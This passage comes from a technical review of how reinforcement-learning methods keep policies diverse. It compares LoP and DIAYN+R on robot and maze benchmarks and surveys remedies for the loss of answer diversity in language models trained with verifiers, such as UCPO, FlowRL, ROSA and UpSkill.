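Unlike LoP, DIAYN+R needs a new training run for each number of skills. On the half-cheetah, the averages were:

| Policies tried | LoP | DIAYN+R | Osa and colleagues |
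|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,413 | 9,114 | 9,465 |
| 10 | 10,589 | 9,680 | 9,547 |
| 20 | 10,691 | 8,933 | 9,617 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The corresponding table in the main text repeats DIAYN+R's five-policy scores in the row for ten policies and puts its ten-policy scores in the row for twenty. That error makes DIAYN+R seem to keep improving, although the text beside the table correctly describes a decline.

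Gaya and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of learning too many different policies, but the decline depends on β. On the ant with β = 0.1, DIAYN+R improved from 3,558 with five skills to 3,833 with ten and 3,949 with twenty. With β = 1, it dropped from 3,759 with ten skills to 2,878 with twenty. The standard deviations at that setting were around 3,000 in several environments, which suggests that some training runs failed completely.

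### Where DIAYN+R did as well or better

On CartPole, episodes last at most 200 steps, and every method scored 200 or very nearly so with a heavy pole, a light pole or a stronger push. The other three tests decided the ranking:

| Change | Single policy | LoP | DIAYN+R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole twice as long | 54.4 | 56.1 | 163.3 |
| Pole a tenth as long | 67.0 | 78.9 | 50.7 |
| Push a tenth as strong | 138.9 | 164.4 | 194.3 |

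Almost all of DIAYN+R's overall lead comes from the long pole, since its gain with the weak push roughly cancels its loss with the short pole. Gaya and colleagues explain that a cart can balance a pole just as well further to the left or right, so skills can visit different states without losing reward during training. This does not explain why balancing the pole in a different place would help when the pole is longer, so the skills probably differed in other ways too.

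In MiniGrid, DIAYN+R's results depended heavily on the form of z. It averaged 0.248 with labels and 0.443 with a continuous z, almost the same as LoP's 0.447. Gaya and colleagues point out that LoP can explore large mazes after training only in a small one. DIAYN+R with a continuous z did this about as well, averaging 0.67 in the two-room mazes against LoP's 0.70, and 0.22 in the four-room mazes against LoP's 0.19. Neither method was reliable in the larger mazes, where the standard deviations were bigger than the averages.

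### The cost of a large β

The ant results show most clearly how the two diversity terms affect task performance. As β rose from 0.1 to 10, DIAYN+R's score in the training environment fell from 7,739 to 4,430, while LoP's stayed near 7,650.

The relative size of the rewards explains why DIAYN+R is so sensitive to β. A score of 7,700 over 1,000 steps is 7.7 per step. With ten skills, a discriminator that guesses at random gives the right skill a probability of 0.1, and log 0.1 is −2.3. An unrecognisable skill therefore loses 0.23 per step at β = 0.1, which hardly matters, but 23 per step at β = 10, which is three times the reward for running.

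Leaving out DIAYN's constant log p(z) term may add to the damage if falling over ends the episode, because a negative reward per step favours falling early.

The scores in the altered environments, with ten policies, show the same pattern in a milder form:

| β | LoP | DIAYN+R | Osa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,991 | 3,833 | 4,020 |
| 1 | 4,031 | 3,759 | 3,947 |
| 10 | 4,012 | 3,400 | 3,945 |

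DIAYN+R loses less here than in training, probably because the training score averages all the skills while K-shot adaptation keeps only the best one. Even at β = 10, the best of ten skills averaged 6,021 when friction was 25% higher.

LoP's stability is useful in practice because anyone preparing for an unknown change has no altered environment in which to tune β. Gaya and colleagues helped the other methods by reporting results for the β that worked best in the tests, which makes LoP's lead more impressive. The exception is DIAYN+R's published average for the ant, 3,759, which is the result for β = 1. The better setting of 0.1 would have narrowed LoP's lead from 272 points to 198.

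### Broken sensors and heavier gravity

The ant's overall average combines two kinds of change. Separating them, again with ten policies, gives a more informative result:

| Method | Changed gravity or friction | Missing sensor readings |
|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 4,785 | 1,610 |
| LoP, β = 1 | 5,520 | 2,330 |
| DIAYN+R, β = 0.1 | 5,488 | 1,933 |
| DIAYN+R, β = 1 | 5,154 | 2,165 |
| Osa and colleagues, β = 0.1 | 5,462 | 2,350 |

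When gravity or friction changed, LoP and the better-tuned DIAYN+R performed almost equally well. DIAYN+R was ahead in all five milder tests, and LoP in the three hardest. Nearly all of LoP's overall lead comes from the tests with missing sensor readings, where it beat DIAYN+R at β = 0.1 in all seven.

This fits the argument for LoP from the two-sensor example. But the method of Osa and colleagues, which has no weight penalty, did equally well when readings were missing. It makes the actions depend on z, which may also change how the policy uses its sensors. The result therefore supports having policies that react differently to the same state, but it doesn't show that their weights must be orthogonal.

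DIAYN+R had one large success on the ant. With gravity at 1.5 times its normal strength, a single policy scored 380, the best of ten LoP policies averaged 1,711, and DIAYN+R with β = 1 averaged 4,564. That last average had a standard deviation of 2,033, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but DIAYN+R also scored higher with other numbers of policies. With twenty, DIAYN+R at β = 10 averaged 4,231, with a standard deviation of 121, against 2,111 for LoP.

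With ten skills and β = 0.1, DIAYN+R scored only 921 in heavy gravity. It succeeded there only when the diversity reward was strong enough to make the ant worse at its original task. A slower or unusual gait may work poorly in normal gravity but keep the ant upright when it weighs more. Kumar and colleagues reported a similar result, in which the half-cheetah policy that was worst without a disturbance was by far the best under a strong push. LoP trains every policy on its line to score well in the original environment, so it is less likely to keep such a gait.

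With friction 25% higher, however, DIAYN+R at β = 1 scored 6,771, while LoP scored 7,487 and DIAYN+R at β = 0.1 scored 7,695. A user who expects heavy gravity would accept the lower score, but a user who does not know what will change cannot tell whether β = 1 is worth using.

### Recognisable policies and useful ones

DIAYN+R produced more recognisable policies than LoP. In Gaya and colleagues' classifier test on the half-cheetah, the success rate was 100% for DIAYN+R. For LoP, it was 82% in the training environment and 87% in altered ones.

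A classifier recognised DIAYN+R's policies perfectly, but they were not more useful as alternatives than LoP's. With five policies, DIAYN+R scored 9,114 on the altered half-cheetahs, while LoP scored 10,413. DIAYN+R's reward favours policies that a classifier can recognise, and small differences in posture can be enough for perfect recognition.

Gaya and colleagues conclude that it seems better to train good policies with different weights than to make them behave differently during training. The half-cheetah results support this, but the results for CartPole and the ant in heavy gravity are exceptions.

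### Training the same policy five times

A simpler way to get five policies is to train five times from different random starting weights. On the half-cheetah, Gaya and colleagues found that the best of five separate policies averaged 9,410 in the altered versions. That beat DIAYN+R with five skills and nearly matched Osa and colleagues' method, which scored 9,465.

Separate training without any diversity term therefore captured 63% of LoP's gain over a single policy. Ordinary variation between training runs is enough to explain that gain. Scores in one altered version typically had a standard deviation of 2,130 between runs. If they followed a bell curve, the best of five runs would be about 2,470 points above the average, more than the actual gain of 1,713.

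Five separate policies need five times as much training as one, while LoP and DIAYN+R train about as fast as a single policy. On this task, LoP also got better results than the five separate policies. DIAYN+R got slightly worse results, so its only advantage over them was that it needed less training.

LoP's higher score could still be due either to useful alternatives on the line or to better individual policies produced by training on a line. The published averages for LoP start at five policies, so they do not show how well one policy from the middle of the line would do. Going from five policies to twenty raised the average by less than 3%, which suggests that having more policies to choose from was not the main reason for the high scores. Wortsman and colleagues had found that the midpoint of a line of image classifiers could be more accurate than a normally trained network, so LoP's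 individual policies may well be better too.

The ant results help a little here, because LoP and DIAYN+R at β = 0.1 scored similarly in the training environment. LoP's lead in the altered environments was only 5% on the ant, compared with 9% on the half-cheetah.

### What the penalty contributed

Comparing a line trained with β = 0 to an otherwise identical line trained with the penalty would measure the penalty's own effect, but Gaya and colleagues report no run with β = 0. They tested β = 0.1, 1 and 10 on the ant, but the cosine ended at zero in all three cases, so these are almost the same experiment repeated. In the corridor maze they tested values as low as 0.01, which gave LoP its best average.

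Without the penalty, the two ends of the line might move closer together, as they did in Wortsman and colleagues' image classifiers, leaving ten nearly identical policies to choose from. This might not happen with policies, because reinforcement learning gives noisier updates. Testing this would require a run with β = 0.

Two other experiments on the half-cheetah suggest that the penalty is not sufficient by itself. Both used three weight vectors and the same penalty with β = 1. One drew its policies from the triangle between the three vectors, and the other drew them from a Bézier curve,

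θ = (1 − z)²θ₁ + 2z(1 − z)θ₂ + z²θ₃.

With ten policies, the triangle averaged 9,506 and the curve 8,331, compared with 10,589 for the line. The curve also scored below five separate policies. Gaya and colleagues note that the triangle and the curve both need more training samples than LoP, so slower learning may explain part of the difference. Scores depend on the shape of the set of policies and how well it trains, as well as on the angle between the weight vectors.

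This comparison did not test DIAYN at full strength either. The original method rewards random actions, partly to push skills further apart. On the robots, Gaya and colleagues fixed the amount of randomness and let each policy learn only the average value of its actions, so the entropy term that rewards randomness was constant and could not affect training. DIAYN+R is also the simplest way to combine diversity with a task reward. The results do not show how LoP would compare with a method that requires a minimum task reward, such as DOMiNO.

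### Subspaces without the penalty

CSP, the later method that stores a growing set of weight vectors, has no cosine term, so its results are indirect evidence. In Gaya and colleagues' tests on a simulated humanoid, CSP learned four tasks in turn and averaged 1.76 times the performance of four separate networks. Over eight series of three robot-arm tasks, also learned in turn, CSP averaged 0.65. Separate networks averaged 0.60 when each started from random weights and 0.65 when each started from the previous task's network.

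A subspace can therefore contain useful policies without a weight-cosine penalty. But CSP freezes its old weight vectors and trains each new one on a different task, so the differences between tasks keep the vectors apart. LoP trains both ends together on a single task, where they are more likely to converge on one solution and a penalty is more useful.

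## Diversity loss and its remedies in language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of a word. For mathematics and programming, developers often train it with a verifier, a program that gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. All correct answers receive the same reward, so training can converge on a few of them.

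How much variety a study finds depends on what it counts as a different solution. Solutions can differ in wording, method or final answer. If a maths problem has only one right answer, correct solutions can differ only in wording and method.

### Pass@k

Many studies use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a question is right. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

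pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. On a single question, pass@1 and pass@64 always rise or fall together, but their averages over several questions can move in opposite directions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer to question A | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of a right answer to question B | 5% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 17.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@64 | 98% | 53% |

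The model now answers A reliably but has almost stopped finding the answer to B.

Pass@k measures variety only indirectly. A model that always gives the same correct proof has a pass@64 of 100%, as does a model that produces ten different correct proofs. Pass@k falls when a model stops reaching any correct answer to some questions.

### Trained models and their base models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Their maths tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts.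 Tests on programming and on maths problems with images gave similar results.

In a separate run, one model's pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while its pass@256 fell steadily.

A model can also get credit by guessing. Answers in AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest questions that the models had answered. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing does not explain most of the base models' success, at least in this small sample.

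Three possible repairs did little in their tests:

- Six training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results.
- A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.
- Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, to match the base model's entropy, raised pass@k slightly but not to the base model's level.

Training on solutions written by a stronger model did raise the whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

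Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not add new ones. They leave open whether much larger training runs would change this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues in its title that training with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

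Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Not Past*, report results that qualify the finding. The table gives pass@1 and pass@128 as percentages, averaged over five maths benchmarks. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and MEDS is their own method.

| Starting model | No further training | GRPO | DAPO | MEDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.4 / 75.4 | 45.6 / 74.2 | 46.6 / 80.3 | 52.5 / 81.8 |
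| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.6 / 75.7 | 51.9 / 81.4 | 55.6 / 82.9 | 56.5 / 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 / 75.6 | 50.4 / 78.0 | 63.1 / 80.2 | 66.7 / 84.6 |

GRPO raised pass@128 for two of the three models, and DAPO raised it for all three. The contrast with Yue and colleagues' results is sharpest for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because they also tested a trained version of it and found that the base model eventually overtook the trained one.

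The test settings may explain part of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and allowed 16,384 tokens per answer. The later study used a temperature of 1.0 and allowed 3,072 or 7,168 tokens, which may handicap a base model that gives long-winded answers. The base model might also overtake the trained model at a k above 128. A fall in pass@k is therefore common after this training but not inevitable.

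MEDS works on wrong answers. It keeps a record of a model's past errors on each question, groups similar ones and subtracts

min(α log(|C| + 1), β)

from the reward of a new error, where |C| is the size of its group. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the penalty is 0.07 for a group of one and reaches its maximum at seven. Two errors count as similar if the model's internal signals are similar at the point where it begins its final answer, so rewording a mistake should not avoid the penalty. Compared with DAPO, MEDS raised pass@128 by 1.2 to 4.4 points.

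### The same loss in an image generator

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues analyse and measure collapse in image generators. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce images that score well on PickScore, a model of human preferences. Two images count as different if another neural network rates them as visually different, so there is no need to separate differences in wording from differences in method. DreamSim diversity is the average visual distance between images, and the Vendi score estimates the effective number of different images.

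| | Reward | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.27 | 0.75 | 79 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 37 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 44 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 45 |

GRPO roughly halved both measures of diversity. DRIFT, the proposed remedy, makes three changes. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a cluster of similar ones, which removes outliers with extreme rewards. It adds random noise to the numerical form of the prompt. It also gives each image a capped bonus for differing from the others in its group.

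DRIFT recovered about half of the lost diversity, as measured by DreamSim. Its bonus also uses DreamSim, so the Vendi score is a fairer test. On that score, DRIFT did barely better than a KL penalty, though it achieved a much higher reward.

The bonus as DRIFT uses it can change the best policy, although the paper includes a theorem that the bonus leaves it unchanged. By the paper's formula, the total bonus is proportional to the diversity of the finished image, so an unusual image can outscore one with a slightly higher reward. A bonus that left the best policy unchanged could not prevent collapse at that optimum.

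### Equal probability for every correct answer

Lochab and colleagues propose a direct remedy, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO). Let Z be the total probability of correct answers to a question, q(y) the share of Z that goes to a particular correct answer y, and u an equal share for each. UCPO maximises

log Z − τ KL(u ‖ q).

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second penalises dividing probability unevenly among them. For two correct answers, the KL divergence is 0 for an even split, 0.51 for a 90/10 split and 1.61 for a 99/1 split. At any τ above zero, the optimum divides all the probability equally among the correct answers.

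In training, UCPO changes how much each correct answer in a group counts. With n correct answers, GRPO gives each a weight of 1/n. UCPO uses

w_i = (1 − τ)/n + τ v_i / Σv,

where v_i is one divided by the answer's probability. Suppose a group contains answer A three times and answer B once, and A is three times as likely as B. GRPO gives A 75% of the total weight. UCPO gives it 62.5% at τ = 0.5 and 50% at τ = 1. An answer that doesn't appear in the group still gets nothing.

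The theory treats y as a cluster of solutions with the same method, but the formula uses the probability of a specific text, so every rewording counts as a different answer. Long texts also make the weights extreme. Two correct solutions of several hundred tokens can differ in probability by a factor of a million. Applied literally, the formula would give the rarer one almost all of the τ term.

The experiments used 10,000 competition problems for training and five maths benchmarks for testing. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64, in per cent. The last column shows whichever of five other diversity methods had the highest pass@64.

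| Starting model | GRPO | UCPO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 / 74.8 | 39.7 / 78.3 | 35.1 / 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 / 79.7 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 46.4 / 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 / 68.4 | 33.9 / 73.2 | 32.1 / 72.4 |

UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO. It led the best alternative by less than one point in every row, but it lost less accuracy on single attempts. The comparison omits the untrained models, so it does not show whether UCPO fully prevented the loss of coverage.

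A second measure comes closer to counting distinct solution methods. For each correct solution, it gives the share of mathematical expressions that appear in no other correct solution to the same problem. UCPO raised the average from 0.182 to 0.215, while an ordinary entropy bonus lowered it to 0.154. These results are useful evidence because rewording the sentences around an equation does not affect the score, although writing the same step in a different algebraic form might.

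### Smoothing only the correct answers

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, change the reward itself. A correct answer y earns

1 − γ log p_ref(y),

where p_ref is the model before training. Unlikely correct answers therefore earn more. Wrong answers keep a reward of 0 in the basic version.

With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each correct answer a probability proportional to p_ref(y)^(1 − γ/β). If one correct answer was four times as likely as another before training, the ratio becomes 2:1 at γ = β/2, 1:1 at γ = β, and 1:4 at γ = 2β. Setting γ = β makes the same correction among correct answers as MARA, which raises rewards to match an anchor.

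Applying the bonus to all answers would also favour unusual mistakes, which is the weakness of an ordinary entropy bonus. Gai and colleagues found that an entropy bonus improved results on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, but worsened them on the MATH500 benchmark. An entropy penalty had the opposite effects. They explain that variety helps more on Countdown because its puzzles have many correct solutions. Their practical method, DS-GRPO, also adds a multiple of the log-probability to the reward of wrong answers. Log-probabilities are negative, so this lowers the reward of every wrong answer, especially the unlikely ones.

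In reported tests on five models with up to eight billion parameters, DS-GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@k on every dataset and model, with gains of up to 6.7% on AIME 2024. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so 6.7 percentage points is two questions.

The theory is less convincing than the results. Gai and colleagues blame collapse partly on a "reinforcement bias", in which an answer's gain is proportional to its original probability. But proportional gains leave the ratio between two correct answers unchanged. The other cause they give, that training can only reinforce answers it has sampled, does change the ratio. The main theorem is meant to show that the method gives at least as much variety as an entropy bonus, but the printed inequality points the other way, probably because of a misprint.

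As in UCPO, the training formula treats each distinct text as a different answer. To compare tasks, Gai and colleagues count the distinct correct solutions to each problem.

### Matching a reward distribution

*FlowRL* (2025) replaces reward maximisation with a target distribution, in which better answers are more likely but no single answer has to win. It trains the model by flow balancing. In its simplest form, this technique minimises

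(log Z + log π(y) − r(y)/α)²

over sampled answers y, where α is a temperature and Z is a number that the method learns for each question. If two correct answers have equal rewards but probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, no value of Z makes both errors zero, because the logarithms differ by 1.10. The error disappears only when the probabilities match.

The best policy under this target is the same as under an entropy bonus of strength α, and it gives every wrong answer a small probability. Any advantage over an entropy bonus must therefore come from how training approaches the target.

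*FlowRL* reports average improvements of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO on maths benchmarks, and consistently better results on programming. These scores fit the idea that keeping several lines of reasoning helps a model learn, but they measure only correctness, not the number of lines of reasoning. In the simple formula above, different wordings again count as different answers.

### A distribution over reward functions

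The methods so far keep a single reward and change how training responds to it. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* argues that variety is the sensible response when one does not know exactly which reward is right. Its method, Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA), draws n answers and scores them under several reward functions R. In the main version, only the best answer counts for each function:

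maximise the average over R of max(R(y₁), …, R(yₙ)).

Suppose one function rewards only answer A, another rewards only answer B, and both are equally likely. With two samples (n = 2), a model that always answers A scores 0.5 on average. A model that splits evenly between A and B scores 0.75, because it produces the rewarded answer at least once with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Both parts of the method are necessary. If a single function rewarded A and B equally, always answering A would be optimal.

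The split depends on how likely each function is. If the first function is 70% likely, the best policy gives A 70% of the time with n = 2 and 53% of the time with n = 8.

An answer gets credit under a function only if removing it would lower the group's best score. If a group of eight contains three copies of A and one B, the copies of A get no credit and B gets full credit under its function. Credit becomes rare as the policy improves, which can slow learning. A softer version of the maximum reduces this problem.

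The main language-model test used Gemma 2 with two billion parameters and four reward functions. Each rewarded correct solutions to maths problems only within a different length range, from under 400 characters to over 4,000. Ordinary training mostly produced solutions of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced solutions in all four ranges without lowering overall pass@k. The test distinguished solutions only by length, so a long solution may use the same method as a short one and explain it more fully.

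In another test, eight judges graded each answer, but only six, three or one of them used the right solution, depending on the setting. The model had no information about which judges were reliable. ROSA performed better than ordinary training and two cautious methods, one that used the lowest grade and one that subtracted a penalty for disagreement. It also had a higher pass@k on AIME 2025, which was not in the training data.

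Someone has to supply the reward functions for ROSA. Functions for different length ranges are easy to define, but a function for each method of proof would require a way to recognise the methods.

### Why not multiply reward by diversity

The ROSA paper also objects to the popular shortcut of multiplying each answer's reward by its average distance from the other answers in the group. If a question has one correct answer, which the model gives with probability p, and any two different answers have a distance of 1, the expected score is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. In a group of eight, four correct answers receive a total of 4 × 4/7, or about 2.3, while eight correct answers receive zero.

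A second version multiplies the group's average reward by the number of distinct answers, divided by the group size. If A and B are correct and C is wrong, the group A, A, B, B scores 1 × 2/4 = 0.5. The group A, A, B, C scores 0.75 × 3/4 = 0.56, so replacing a correct answer with a wrong one raises the score.

These examples show that the objectives can rank policies badly, but a model trained on them may not follow that ranking. Many training algorithms treat the diversity factor as fixed when they update the policy. In the first example, the correct answer then has a reward of 1 − p and wrong answers have zero, so training still moves towards the correct answer, but more and more slowly. The ROSA paper acknowledges that one method of this kind kept diversity and brought significant gains.

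Adding a diversity bonus avoids some of the bad rankings, but the weight then needs careful tuning, as with DIAYN+R.

### Skill inputs

Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, adapt mutual-information skills to language models. Benjamin Eysenbach, who led the work on DIAYN, is a co-author. The skill z is a number in the prompt, such as "Strategy 3". On top of the correctness reward, each token earns

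log p(token | text so far, z) − log p̄(token | text so far),

where p̄ is the average probability over all the skills. If a token has a probability of 0.9 under its own skill and 0.1 under each of four others, p̄ is 0.26 and the token earns 1.24 nats. The model supplies all these probabilities itself, so the method needs no discriminator.

Unlike DIAYN's objective, this reward encourages skills to differ in their actions. In a language model, every action becomes part of the next state, so all the information about the skill comes from the choice of tokens. The reward therefore measures differences in wording, and two skills can earn it by phrasing the same method in two ways.

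Shah and colleagues describe the sum of these rewards as an estimate of the mutual information between the skill and the whole text. With five skills, the mutual information cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The sum can exceed this limit because p̄ keeps weighting the skills equally after earlier words have revealed which skill is in use. This may be an advantage, because an exact estimate would stop rewarding differences once the first few words identified the skill.

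At test time, the user takes one answer from each skill. This can raise the chance that at least one answer is correct, even if average accuracy stays the same. If one skill solves a question with probability 0.8 and the other never solves it, at least one answer is correct 80% of the time, compared with 64% for two independent attempts that each succeed with probability 0.4.

In a small arithmetic puzzle, GRPO alone reached 79.3% for both pass@1 and pass@5, because all five attempts were nearly identical. UpSkill reached a pass@5 of 89.7%, but its pass@1 was only 39.0%. Five independent attempts that each succeeded 39% of the time on every puzzle would reach 92%, so the score alone does not show that the skills complemented each other. The skills tended to use different arithmetic operations, which is better evidence that they did.

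The larger test used five skills and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with 2,000 problems for training and 500 for testing. The table shows the change in pass@5 relative to the model before training, in percentage points.

| Starting model | Correctness reward only | With the skill reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | +3.8 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +5.2 | −9.8 |

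For Qwen, the skill reward alone, with no information about which answers were right, raised pass@5 by 5.2 points. For Llama, adding it to the correctness reward gained 0.8 points, or four questions out of 500. The results for both models leave out training runs in which correctness did not improve or the skill reward stayed near zero, so a new user should expect a smaller gain on average.

On the HumanEval programming benchmark, models trained with the skill reward did no better than those trained without it, and the Llama model did much worse than before training. Using more than five skills, or comparing answers by meaning instead of wording, did not significantly improve results on GSM8K.

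Shah and colleagues also prove that the improvement in pass@k has lower and upper bounds that rise with the mutual information. The proof assumes that a skill whose answers differ from the original model's also differs from it in accuracy, so it doesn't cover the main risk, which is that skills change only their wording.

### Penalties on adapter weights

Keeping two full language models apart in weight space would take a lot of memory and compute. LoRA adapters need less, because they leave each large weight matrix W frozen and add the product BA of two much smaller matrices. Matrix A picks out a few directions in the input, and B turns them into a change in the output.

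*Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) trains a set of policies, each with its own adapter on a shared frozen model. Each policy gives one answer to a question, and training scores the answers as a set, so variety comes from the policies' behavior rather than from a penalty on their weights.

An orthogonality penalty for adapters does exist, but for another purpose. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) adds a new adapter each time a model learns a fact. It uses the O-LoRA penalty,

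λ Σ ‖A_i A_kᵀ‖²,

where A_k belongs to the new adapter and the sum covers all earlier ones. Each entry of A_i A_kᵀ is the dot product of a row from one adapter and a row from the other, so the penalty is zero when the adapters read orthogonal directions. The aim is to stop new facts from disturbing old ones. All the adapters stay active together and form a single policy, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would give different answers separately.

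Few studies have directly tested whether weight penalties diversify a language model's answers. The penalties may fail, because two adapters could use orthogonal but redundant features, like the two sensors in the earlier example, and still produce identical text.
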